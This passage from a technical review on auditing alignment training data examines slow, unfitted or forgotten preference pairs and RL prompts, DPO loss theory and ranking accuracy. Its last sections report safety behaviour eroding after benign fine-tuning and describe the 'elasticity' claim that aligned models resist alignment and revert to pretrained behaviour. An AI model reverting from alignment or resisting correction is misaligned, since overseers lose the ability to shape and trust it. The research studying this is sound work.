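Later work makes it doubtful that slow pairs are reliably harmful, so an auditor may not even be able to treat slowness as a sign of a problem with the data or its effect on the model. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the difference between the two responses' scores and trained Llama 3 8B on 5,000 pairs from each. Loss fell more slowly on pairs with similar scores, and training on them produced a worse model. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that score differences are a poor guide to the difficulty of individual pairs, because a weak relationship can still show up in the averages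 of large groups.

Pang and colleagues then handled the hard pairs separately, using DPO for the easier pairs and SFT on the preferred responses of the 7,387 closest ones. With Llama 3 8B, this gave an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 36.7%, compared with 16.8% for DPO on all pairs, although it scored lower than DPO on Arena-Hard. The preferred responses were apparently good examples to learn from. The model had trouble learning how they differed from very similar alternatives, which one would not expect if the preferred behaviour conflicted with its pretrained tendencies.

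They also reran Selective DPO. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates in percent, along with length-controlled rates, which correct for judges' preference for longer answers. The two studies used different judge models, so DPO and Selective DPO can be compared only within each row.

| Study and starting model | DPO | Selective DPO | DPO, length-controlled | Selective DPO, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
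| Gao and colleagues, Mistral 7B | 12.5 | 28.9 | 15.1 | 27.1 |
| Gao and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 15.5 | 25.3 | 18.2 | 24.9 |
| Pang and colleagues, Mistral 7B | 4.7 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Pang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 16.8 | 30.4 | 9.4 | 8.9 |
| Pang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B Instruct | 20.3 | 1.1 | 19.5 | 3.3 |

In the rerun, the length-controlled advantage disappeared for both base models, and performance collapsed for the version of Llama already trained to follow instructions. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer responses. They also report worse results in mathematics. On GSM8K, which consists of school-level word problems, Mistral 7B scored 30.4% after DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO, but recovered to 28.6% when they kept 60% of the pairs instead of half. They attribute the drop partly to the loss of mathematical pairs and partly to answers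 in the wrong format.

The opposite selection rule can also work. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, kept only the 10% of pairs with the smallest scaled margins, measured with a separate model already trained with DPO. These include pairs with negative margins, where DPO had moved that model towards the rejected response. Training on this subset beat using the full dataset in seven of eight AlpacaEval 2 comparisons across four datasets, sometimes narrowly. It also beat a baseline that Qi and colleagues attribute to Gao et al., but they describe that baseline as using a reward model's uncertainty, which is not how Selective DPO works.

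Qi and colleagues also trained reward models, which score responses, on the same selections. For all four datasets, the reward models trained on the hardest tenth of the data beat those trained on all of it on the safety part of a standard test. The largest gap was 84.5% against 80.1%. They did worse on the reasoning part every time. A developer who discards hard pairs to improve the average win rate could be discarding some of the most useful safety data.

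In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ranked preference pairs by their estimated influence on a separate set of preferences, then continued DPO on each third of the ranking. The middle third worked best, steadily lowering the loss on test pairs. The top third helped at first but then led to overfitting, and the bottom third raised the loss. Their less compute-intensive selection method also chose different pairs for different models, with more overlap within a model family than between families.

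A conflict is between an example and a particular model's dispositions, so a pair that every model learns slowly is probably just difficult, unless the models all acquired the same disposition from similar pretraining text. A pair that one model learns slowly and comparable models learn quickly would be a better candidate for a conflict. None of these studies checked whether such pairs reveal anything about the slow model's behaviour.

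### Why a model learns some behaviours first

*Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (Im and Li, 2024) proposes a theory in which learning speed in DPO depends mainly on distinguishability, meaning how far apart the model's internal representations of the two kinds of example are. The model learns behaviours with high distinguishability first.

The main experiments trained Llama 2 7B to adopt personas, such as agreeableness or belief in Buddhism. Each persona had 500 statements that fit it and 500 that did not. The model was asked whether it would say each statement, and the preferred answer was "Yes" for statements that fit and "No" for the others. The model converts each prompt into a hidden state, a list of $d$ numbers from which its output layer calculates the next token's probabilities. Distinguishability is the distance between the average hidden states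 of the "Yes" statements, $\mu_+$, and the "No" statements, $\mu_-$.

The theory covers the case where only the output layer trains. At the first step every statement has the same loss and therefore the same weight in the update. The change to the output layer is proportional to

$$b=\hat\mu_+-\hat\mu_-$$

where the hats mean averages over the training statements. If the two averages are close together, the "Yes" and "No" statements push the weights in nearly opposite directions and mostly cancel out. If they are far apart, much more of the update survives. Im and Li prove that, under certain conditions on how spread out the hidden states are, the output weights $W$ very probably satisfy

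$$\lVert W(t)-W(0)\rVert\le 6\beta'\eta t\,\frac{\lVert\mu_+-\mu_-\rVert}{\sqrt d}$$

after $t$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\beta'$ is a rescaled β. Halving the distance halves the limit on how far the weights can move. This is only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that distinguishable behaviours are quick to learn. A second theorem, with stricter conditions, supplies a minimum rate of improvement that also grows with the distance.

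When a dataset teaches several behaviours at once, the first update is proportional to the average of their $b$ vectors, $\bar b$. How much it helps behaviour $i$ depends on the dot product $\bar b\cdot b_i$. For example, if two behaviours have $b_1=(4,0)$ and $b_2=(0,1)$, the average is $(2,0.5)$ and the dot products are 8 and 0.5, so the first behaviour improves sixteen times as much as the second. If $b_2$ were $(-1,0)$, the average would be $(1.5,0)$ and the second dot product would be −1.5, so the first update would make the model worse at the second behaviour. A behaviour can be slow to learn because its examples are hard to tell apart, or because training on other behaviours in the dataset pushes the model away from it.

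In the simplified case where only the output layer trains, we cannot tell from the DPO loss whether the model originally favoured a persona or opposed it. The loss depends on the hidden states and on $W(t)-W(0)$, but not on $W(0)$ itself. Im and Li's equations therefore imply that two models with the same hidden states but opposite initial answers would have identical loss trajectories. Reversing every label would also leave the trajectory unchanged, because the weights would move the same distance in the opposite direction.

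The symmetry no longer holds exactly when the whole model trains, because the hidden states then change too, but distinguishability still affected how fast the loss fell. When Im and Li trained all of Llama 2 7B on five personas separately, loss fell fastest for the most distinguishable, belief in Buddhism, and slowest for the least distinguishable, belief in average utilitarianism. The order held for several values of β, and Mistral 7B showed a similar pattern. Llama 2 probably learned average utilitarianism slowly because its hidden states did not separate statements of that theory very clearly from statements against it, not because it was specially resistant to the theory.

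### An aligned model that learned the reverse faster

Im and Li ran an experiment that comes close to testing the proposal's first premise, that conflict delays learning. They took an original Llama 2 7B and a copy they had already trained with DPO to adopt a persona, then trained both on the same statements with the preferences reversed. If an opposing disposition slows learning, the copy should have learned more slowly, because it had just learned to give the opposite answers. Its loss fell significantly faster than the original model's.

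This happened for one persona with low distinguishability and one with high distinguishability, and again for two personas in Mistral 7B. Im and Li attribute it to the earlier DPO having moved the hidden states of the two kinds of statement further apart, a separation they observed in plots. The aligned model was more strongly opposed to the new labels, but it also represented the distinction they depended on more clearly, so reversing its answers was a relatively simple change.

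In this experiment, the model learned faster when it was more strongly disposed against the examples and also drew the relevant distinction more clearly. An auditor who treats slow learning as a sign of resistance could therefore miss a strong conflict because the clear distinction let the model adapt quickly. The auditor could also flag an example because the model drew the distinction poorly, even though it had no particular disposition against the example.

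Im and Li repeated the test on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgments about which of two assistant replies is more helpful or less harmful. The aligned model's loss again fell faster on the reversed preferences. Within 100 steps, the difference between its log-probabilities for the originally preferred and rejected replies was close to the base model's. Another possible reason for the speed is that the new training was undoing a recent and shallow change. The experiments don't distinguish this explanation from the one about clearer representations, because the same DPO training produced both the preference and those representations.

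The counterexample may not extend to pretrained dispositions. The disposition in these experiments came from a short DPO run on the same statements, whereas a pretrained disposition may come from a huge amount of varied text and be harder to reverse. The result shows that opposition doesn't always slow learning, but it leaves open whether deep pretrained dispositions usually do. A proper test would need models that can distinguish the examples equally well but differ in the strength of their preference between them.

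### Mapping preference data from outside the model

Because difficulty has so many causes, a measure of each pair that does not depend on the training run would help. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) offers one by adapting dataset cartography to preference data. The map plots scores of the responses themselves instead of a model's confidence and variability during training. These scores can come from a judge model, a reward model or a comparison with a reference answer by GPT-4o.

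The vertical axis is the average score of each prompt's candidate responses, and the horizontal axis is the variance of those scores. Two good responses that score 0.9 and 0.7 have an average of 0.8 and a variance of 0.01. Two bad responses that score 0.3 and 0.1 have the same small gap, and so the same variance, but their average is only 0.2.

Lee and colleagues put the third of the data with the highest variance in one region, then split the rest into high and low average quality. They trained Llama 3 8B on each region with SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model. Training on the region of consistently good responses gave an AlpacaEval win rate of 25.2%, compared with 17.5% for the full dataset, 5.2% for the low-quality region and 4.2% for the high-variance region. With DPO, the good region and the full dataset were about equal, at 17.7% and 18.2%. The poor result for high-variance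 data is the opposite of what Pang and colleagues found, since their best group had the largest score differences.

Unlike DPO loss, the SimPO runs also show which response the model assigned a higher probability before training, because SimPO compares the two responses' probabilities directly, without a reference model. Among good responses, the model often started by assigning the rejected response a higher probability, but its accuracy rose steadily. Accuracy improved much less among low-quality responses. A wrong initial ranking therefore did not by itself make a pair slow to learn. This is only weak evidence about dispositions, though, because when both responses are good, a wrong initial ranking may reflect a near tie.

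The map can also help find bad labels. Lee and colleagues looked at the prompts where their scores disagreed most with the dataset's ratings. One prompt asked for only the name of a singer. The response that gave only the correct name, LaVern Baker, had a lower rating in the dataset than one that named Cher and added an unrelated question about a poem.

Such a map would be most useful to an auditor alongside the loss record. If a model is slow to learn a pair in which one response is clearly better, a bad label or a near tie is a less likely explanation, and a conflict with the model's pretrained tendencies is a more likely one. Lee and colleagues did not test this combination, and their outside scores agreed with people's choices only about 68% of the time on about 5,200 pairs with human labels.

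## Alignment examples that are never fitted

Examples that are never fitted seem like the best place to search for conflicts, because alignment training might fail to overcome a strong enough pretrained disposition. In preference training, however, a pair can reach a low loss while the model still gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one, so whether the pair counts as fitted depends on whether the auditor checks the loss or the probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a model may have a persistently low success rate on a prompt only because it lacks the skill to answer it.

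### Where the DPO loss comes from

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023 as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a reward model that gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. They then train the language model $\pi$ to earn high scores without moving far from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, by maximising

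$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' distributions over responses differ. A larger β makes it more costly to depart from the reference model. The model that maximises this expression has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

It multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

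$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x)$$

The derivation also needs the Bradley–Terry model of human choice. Under this model, the probability that people prefer response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Subtracting one reward from the other removes $Z(x)$, which would be impractical to compute. DPO then puts the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and minimises the negative log-probability of the recorded preferences. For one pair, the loss is

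$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The expression in square brackets is the preference margin. It is zero at the first step, so the loss starts at $-\ln\sigma(0)$, the 0.693 given earlier, regardless of how probable the preferred response is relative to the rejected one.

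### A low loss with the wrong preference

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) worked out how far the loss must fall before the model's preference changes. They count a pair as correctly ranked if the model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs ranked correctly.

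Let $c$ be the reference model's log-ratio in favour of the rejected response:

$$c=\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)-\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$$

A positive $c$ means that the reference model ranks the pair wrongly. The DPO loss can then be written as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}+c\right]\right)$$

The trained model ranks the pair correctly exactly when the first term in the brackets is zero or more. Since the loss falls as the bracket grows, this gives Theorem 4.1 of the paper: the ranking is correct if and only if

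$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}\le-\ln\sigma(\beta c)$$

The table shows the highest loss compatible with a correct ranking when β is 0.1.

| $c$, in nats | Probability of rejected response relative to preferred, before training | Highest loss with a correct ranking |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1/22,000 | 1.313 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.598 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 0.313 |
| 50 | 5 × 10²¹ | 0.0067 |

Suppose two pairs both reach a loss of 0.5, one with a $c$ of −10 and the other with a $c$ of 10. The model ranks the first pair correctly, but in the second it still gives the rejected response about 290 times the probability of the preferred one. An auditor who sees only the losses can't tell these pairs apart.

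The learned step in Gao and colleagues' work on slow pairs has the same problem. Their threshold corresponds to a margin of 40 nats, so a pair with a $c$ of 60 would count as learned even though its rejected response was still hundreds of millions of times as probable as the preferred one.

Pairs with a large $c$ are also hard to finish learning because the training signal weakens as the margin $m$ grows. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) gives the strength of a pair's DPO update as proportional to $1-\sigma(\beta m)$. This factor is 0.5 for every pair at the start of training. For a pair with a $c$ of 50 and a β of 0.1, it falls to 0.0067 by the time the two responses are equally probable, so the signal is about 75 times weaker at the point where the ranking would change.

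With identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO, a perfect fit can even guarantee the wrong ranking. The loss is the squared difference between the margin and a fixed target, $1/(2\tau)$, where developers choose the constant τ. If τ is 0.1, the target is 5 nats. A pair with a $c$ of 10 then has zero loss when the rejected response is still ahead by 5 nats, and moving further towards the preferred response would raise the loss.

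### Rater agreement against the reference model

Theorem 4.1 applies at any point in training. Theorem 3.1 describes where training would end if the model could fit every pair perfectly and the data recorded the true share of people, α, who prefer $y_w$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

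Taking logarithms, the final model prefers $y_w$ only if

$$c<\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

With a β of 0.1, 80% agreement among raters can reverse a gap of up to 13.9 nats, which is the log-odds of 80% ($\ln 4 \approx 1.386$) divided by β. Agreement of 60% can reverse only 4.1 nats, and 99% can reverse 46. If β is 0.01, each limit is ten times as large. A wrong ranking at the optimum can therefore mean that the disposition was strong, that people disagreed about the pair, or that the developers chose a large β.

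Contradictory data would have much the same effect as disagreement among raters. If a dataset rewards refusal for some requests and compliance for very similar ones, as some OLMo 2 refusal pairs do (see "Tracing misaligned behaviour to training examples"), the effective α may be close to 50%. The limit is then close to zero, and the reference model's preference determines the outcome.

The theorem also implies that, at the optimum, the loss on a pair labelled with the majority's choice is $-\ln\alpha$, because the scaled margin is $\ln(\alpha/(1-\alpha))$. With 80% agreement this is 0.223, whatever the value of $c$. A pair with a $c$ of 5 and a pair with a $c$ of 50 would start and end at the same losses, but the model would prefer the right response in the first and the wrong one in the second. Under these ideal conditions, the final loss depends only on how much people agreed about the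 pair, not on the model's original disposition.

Real training is far from these conditions. Most preference datasets record only one rater's choice or the majority's, so training treats each label as unanimous. A unanimous preference has no finite optimum, because a larger margin always lowers the loss further. How far the model moves depends on when training stops and how the other examples affect it.

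To estimate how much of the problem comes from the objective, Chen and colleagues used Alpaca Farm, a dataset with several human votes per pair. For four openly available preference-tuned models, they calculated the ranking accuracy that perfectly optimizing the objective would produce under a range of β values. The median was between 93% and 99%, but the models' actual accuracy was between 40% and 42%. With perfect optimization, the reference model's preferences would therefore rarely override the raters' preferences, so most of the wrong rankings must have some other cause.

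### What happens to wrongly ranked pairs in training

Most of the preference-tuned models that Chen and colleagues tested had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common preference datasets. DPO seemed to make very little difference. On Alpaca Farm pairs, Zephyr 7B ranked 41.5% correctly after SFT and 42.1% after DPO, while Tülu 2 7B went from 41.9% to 42.1%. These pairs were not necessarily in the models' training data, so the researchers also ran DPO themselves and tracked the training examples.

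They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, with three random seeds for each model. For 1,000 training pairs, they recorded whether the reference model and the model being trained each ranked the pair correctly. In the Pythia run that they report in most detail, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked incorrectly by the time validation loss was lowest, after which it began to overfit. Ranking accuracy didn't improve substantially until long after that point.

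Meanwhile, the average loss on the pairs that stayed wrong kept falling and their average margin kept rising. The same was true of every other group except the pairs that the model ranked correctly at the start and wrongly later. An auditor looking for losses that failed to fall would therefore have missed most of the pairs on which the model kept its original preference.

This does not mean that over 90% of the wrongly ranked pairs meaningfully conflicted with a pretrained disposition, because response length also affects the ranking. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so a long response usually has a lower total than a short one even if each of its words is quite predictable. Chen and colleagues found that the hard pairs were substantially longer than the easy ones. Among their examples, the pair with the largest $c$, 457.6 nats, came from a conversation about VPN services.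 The preferred response was about 150 words of advice on choosing a VPN, and the rejected response was "You're welcome." The value of $c$ works out to roughly 3 nats per word of the preferred response, which is unremarkable for ordinary text.

The next two examples were a long list of bath toys ($c$ = 423.4) and a detailed explanation of brainwashing ($c$ = 418.7). None of the three examples suggests that the model tended to oppose what people wanted. But at a β of 0.1, the loss on the VPN pair would have to fall to about 10⁻²⁰ for the model to rank it correctly.

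The losses on these three pairs were 3.05, 2.2 and 0.95. All are above the starting value of 0.693, so training had moved the model away from the preferred responses relative to the rejected ones. A loss record would flag these pairs, but length may again partly explain the high losses. If β was 0.1, a loss of 3.05 corresponds to a margin of about −30 nats, or a fifth of a nat for each word of the VPN advice. A small change in the probability the model assigns to each word of long answers could produce that margin.

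Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens removes much of the length effect. With this adjustment, the four preference-tuned models ranked 53% or 54% of the Alpaca Farm pairs correctly, instead of 40% to 42%. Length can therefore explain why accuracy was below chance, but not why it was so far from the ideal. The adjustment is imperfect because a model generates responses according to their unadjusted probabilities.

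For an auditor, the most useful part of this work is that $c$ can be calculated from the reference model alone, before training. A pair whose $c$ is large even after adjusting for length is a better candidate for a conflict than one with a high DPO loss, though the preferred response may just be in an unfamiliar style.

A wrong ranking also doesn't necessarily lead to bad behaviour. The two responses in a pair are fixed texts, and the model may be unlikely to write either of them. Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with win rate, which was judged on the model's own responses to 500 prompts. The two rose together early in DPO. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell, even though the test loss was still improving. They suspect that pushing the margins too far damages the writing ability the model gained in pretraining. An auditor who used ranking accuracy to judge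 progress could mistake this decline for better alignment.

### Replies and newer preference methods

Later papers largely accept the finding. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) lists as known limitations that DPO struggles to correct wrong rankings and often fails to make preferred responses more likely. The proposed remedies differ, and the choice among them would change what an auditor sees.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, concluded that training should give less weight to pairs that are hard to correct. Their method multiplies the DPO loss by $p^\gamma$, where $p$ is the sigmoid of the scaled margin and γ is 0.05, which reduces the influence of pairs with very negative margins. Starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, FocalPO had a length-controlled win rate of 54.7% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 48.2% for DPO. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the win rates were 22.5% for FocalPO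 and 20.6% for DPO. A version that gave more weight to pairs with negative margins did worse than DPO.

That comparison is a little uneven because the version focused on wrong pairs used a γ of 1, a much stronger reweighting than 0.05. The two papers also define a wrong ranking differently. Chen and colleagues compare the two responses' current probabilities, while FocalPO counts a pair as wrong if training has moved the model towards the rejected response. No pair is wrong by FocalPO's definition at the first step, because every margin is zero. FocalPO therefore does not directly test whether pairs that oppose the model's original preferences are worth learning. Its results do suggest that developers have an incentive to neglect difficult pairs, so some pairs might remain unfitted because of the training method.

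Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* and try to make the final preference correct. They start from the same trade-off as Theorem 3.1, written in terms of rewards: the RLHF optimum prefers the rejected response whenever $c$ is larger than the difference in reward divided by β. They argue that the usual claim that DPO and RLHF have the same objective fails in these cases, because DPO can improve on the reference model and lower its loss while the rejected response remains more probable. Their method, constrained preference optimization, adds terms that keep the target for the model's preference from being negative, and they report better benchmark results than existing methods. An auditor might learn more about the original disposition from a persistently high loss under this kind of objective, but Yang and colleagues did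 not examine individual pairs for that purpose.

A model can also end up ranking a pair wrongly because of the other pairs in the dataset. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a small example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The model has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can make the second response more likely only by making the first less likely. When the data contained 50 comparisons between the first and third responses but only 5 of each of the other two kinds, DPO gave the responses probabilities of 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32, making the second response the least likely even though it had the highest reward. With 10 comparisons of each kind, the probabilities were 0.21, 0.48 and 0.31, and the second response was the most likely.

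The two runs used the same form of model and differed only in the mix of comparisons. In the first run, the pairs favouring the second response over the first would look never-fitted, but this was because the model was too simple to fit all the comparisons and one comparison dominated the dataset. A large language model is far more flexible, but it still has to fit many examples with the same parameters.

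Ren and Sutherland identify another way a falling loss can mislead an auditor. DPO's loss depends on the difference between the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities, so it can fall even if both responses become less likely. If the preferred response's log-probability drops by 10 nats and the rejected one's by 40, the margin is 30 nats. At a β of 0.1, the loss is 0.049, which looks like an excellent fit.

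The probability that a rejected response loses has to go to other responses. Ren and Sutherland show that pushing down an already unlikely output moves most of the lost probability to whichever output was already most likely, which they call the squeezing effect. Suppose that, at some position in the rejected response, four possible tokens have probabilities of 90%, 7%, 2% and 1%, and an update pushes down the 2% token. If the update acts directly on the scores that the model converts into probabilities, a step of size 1 changes the probabilities to 96.0%, 3.3%, 0.3% and 0.4%. The most likely token gains, while the second and fourth tokens each lose more than half their probability even though the update did not target them.

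This matters for pretrained dispositions because the model's most likely response may not be in the pair at all. For example, a pair meant to discourage flattery might contain two responses from another model, neither of which resembles what the model in training would write. DPO could reach a low loss on this pair while making the model's own flattering reply more likely. Ren and Sutherland did not test such a case, but they found that none of the varied responses they tracked became more likely during DPO. The effect should be weaker when the model itself wrote the responses in the pairs, since these tend to be more probable before DPO begins.

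### Prompts that reinforcement learning barely improves

Reinforcement learning has no fixed pair of responses, and a success rate shows whether the model produces the intended result. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each final answer. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) used success rates to find mathematical problems that a model failed to learn even though it sometimes solved them.

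They called a problem hard if the model's initial success rate was below 10%. A hard problem was "unlearnable" if the model answered it correctly at least once during training but its success rate, estimated from 32 samples, was still below 10% at the end. To reduce noise, they trained each model three times and kept only the problems that got the same label every time. The table gives percentages of the hard problems. The columns don't add up to 100 because some problems got different labels in different runs.

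| Outcome | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearnable | 30.2 | 21.9 | 16.7 |
| Learnable | 25.6 | 31.6 | 14.2 |
| No correct answer during training | 23.5 | 37.7 | 47.2 |

The first row is surprising because a single correct answer among the samples should be enough for training to make that answer more likely. If one of eight sampled answers is right, the group-relative method gives it a weight of about +2.65 and each wrong answer about −0.38.

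Chen, He and Zhao tested several explanations, mainly on the smallest model. One possible explanation was that there were too few correct answers, so they reused old ones to make sure that every group of eight answers contained exactly one correct answer. This slowed progress on the learnable problems, but the gap between the learnable and unlearnable problems remained. They also tried training on the unlearnable problems alone with 64 answers per group, removing the penalty for departing from the reference model, and loosening the limit on how much each update could change a token's probability. None of these changes helped much.

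Under the original model, the log-likelihoods of correct answers to unlearnable problems looked similar to those of correct answers to learnable and easy problems. This is some evidence against a disposition that specifically suppresses the right reasoning, although the comparison covers only correct answers that the model produced.

The model's answers suggest a lack of ability. Chen, He and Zhao asked GPT-5-mini to grade the reasoning behind correct answers and found that the reasoning was much worse for unlearnable problems than for learnable ones. In one case, the model had to find the volume of a three-dimensional region. It described the region as a square, gave some of its corners negative coordinates although the problem ruled these out, multiplied the area by an irrelevant fraction and arrived at the correct volume of 32. Rewarding that answer reinforces mistakes that would rarely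 lead to correct answers on other problems.

Chen, He and Zhao also compared the gradients of different problems, meaning the direction in which a correct answer would change the model. Gradients for easy problems were very similar, but those for unlearnable problems resembled neither the easy ones nor each other, so progress on the rest of the data did little to help the model solve them. When GPT-5 broke the unlearnable problems into simpler parts, the small model learned the parts well but still didn't improve much on the originals. They conclude that the model represents these problems badly and that reinforcement learning has trouble correcting this.

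The test closest to alignment training used SFT to train the smallest model on 800 correct solutions from a larger model, 200 of them for unlearnable problems. The smallest model improved on the learnable and easy problems, but its success rate on the unlearnable ones stayed low. If the obstacle had been a preference for some other kind of answer, training on correct solutions would probably have helped.

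### How reliable the "unlearnable" label is

*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma et al., September 2026) confirms that models improve much more slowly on some problems than on others, but casts doubt on the list of slow problems. Its reanalysis trained the smallest of the three models five times on 1,023 problems, with a shorter answer limit than the original study used. The model did improve on the supposedly unlearnable problems, at a little over a third of the rate for the learnable ones.

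The size of the unlearnable set depended heavily on how the researchers combined the five runs. They began with 292 problems that the model solved no more than 10% of the time. The original rule drops a problem if any run produced no correct answer to it, which left 74. Dropping a problem only if all five runs failed to solve it left 228. Using any single run left between 145 and 150. Requiring agreement between runs changed which kinds of problem could stay on the list, in addition to any noise it removed.

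Sampling noise also makes individual labels unreliable. A problem that the model solves 15% of the time has about a 27% chance of getting three or fewer correct answers out of 32, which would put it below the 10% threshold. When the researchers tested one unchanged model twice with 32 samples per problem, the two lists of hard problems had an overlap of 0.80, measured as the number of problems on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Lists from separately trained models had an overlap of 0.75, so sampling alone could have caused about four fifths of the apparent disagreement between training runs.

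They then estimated how many samples per problem an auditor would need for two lists to agree to a given degree:

| Samples per problem | Expected overlap |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 0.80 |
| 242 | 0.90 |
| 2,111 | 0.95 |

The last two figures are projections beyond the 128 samples used to fit the estimate. All of the figures depend on how many problems lie near the threshold, so they would differ for another model or dataset. Still, training software often draws only about eight samples each time a prompt comes up, so an auditor would need many more before treating one prompt's label as meaningful. Pooling the extra samples also works better than splitting them. A single estimate from 128 samples gave more repeatable lists (overlap of 0.88) than a rule requiring four separate 32-sample estimates to agree (0.79).

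Noise also explains part of the difference in gradients. Easy problems had a median of 65 correct answers for estimating the gradient, while unlearnable ones had 8. In the original comparison, gradients within the easy group were 2.33 times as similar as those within the unlearnable group. With 11 correct answers per problem in both groups, the ratio fell to 1.54. Only 28 of the 71 unlearnable problems had enough correct answers for this check, and these were probably the easier ones.

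Unlearnable problems contributed to an average of 2.1 updates per run, compared with 3.1 for learnable ones, but this shortage of useful updates doesn't fully explain their slow progress either. Of the 156 unlearnable problems, 35 contributed at least as often as the average learnable problem and still improved slowly. The cause is unresolved.

These results are about mathematical ability in models with at most 3 billion parameters, and a strong conflict in alignment training would probably look different. A model that writes fluently can already write a refusal, so it rarely fails to refuse for lack of skill. In a strong conflict, it would hardly ever produce one when sampled. If the intended response appears once in 1,000 samples, a group of eight samples contains it less than 1% of the time, and the chance of seeing it at least once over 20 visits to the prompt is about 15%. Most such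 prompts would fall into the category with no correct answers, which Chen, He and Zhao left out of their analysis of unlearnable problems.

That category is ambiguous as well. In the reanalysis, the original rule removed 218 problems because at least one run had produced no correct answer, but the model solved 116 of them at least once in 128 attempts. An auditor would need to sample more responses before concluding that a model never produces the intended one.

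A short round of SFT might help distinguish a contrary disposition from a missing skill. If a prompt never earns a reward in reinforcement learning but a few demonstrations quickly produce the intended response, including on similar prompts outside the demonstrations, the model probably already had the ability but was disposed against using it. In the charter experiment by Baines and colleagues, 164 conflicting demonstrations were enough to reverse most of a model's choices, because it already knew how to make either choice. The small Qwen model, by contrast, still failed most of the unlearnable problems after training on correct solutions. Neither study of unlearnable problems tried this test with refusals, honesty or any other alignment target.

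## Alignment examples that are forgotten after later training

Developers and users often train a model further after its alignment training, which can make it forget some of what it had learned. If the model reverts towards its pretrained dispositions, the alignment examples it forgets first might be those that conflict most with those dispositions.

Safety behaviour declines even when the later training is harmless. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained assistant versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on three tasks in turn, using all six possible orders: completing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. On average, compliance with 240 harmful requests rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama. The order mattered a lot. Llama's rate after training on the science questions was 10.4%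 when they came first, but averaged 47.7% when they came last.

The models also became less likely to refuse harmless requests that look unsafe. Llama's refusal rate on a difficult set of these fell from 72.4% to 12.3%, so it had lost much of its general tendency to refuse. This fits a return to pretrained behavior, since a base model hasn't been trained to refuse. It also fits the simpler explanation that the three tasks gave the model thousands of examples of doing what it was asked and no reason to refuse.

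### The elasticity account

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that aligned models tend to return to their pretrained behavior. They call this tendency elasticity and divide it into resistance and rebound. Resistance means that a pretrained model tends to keep its original output distribution. Rebound means that a more thoroughly aligned model reverts faster when training pushes it the other way.

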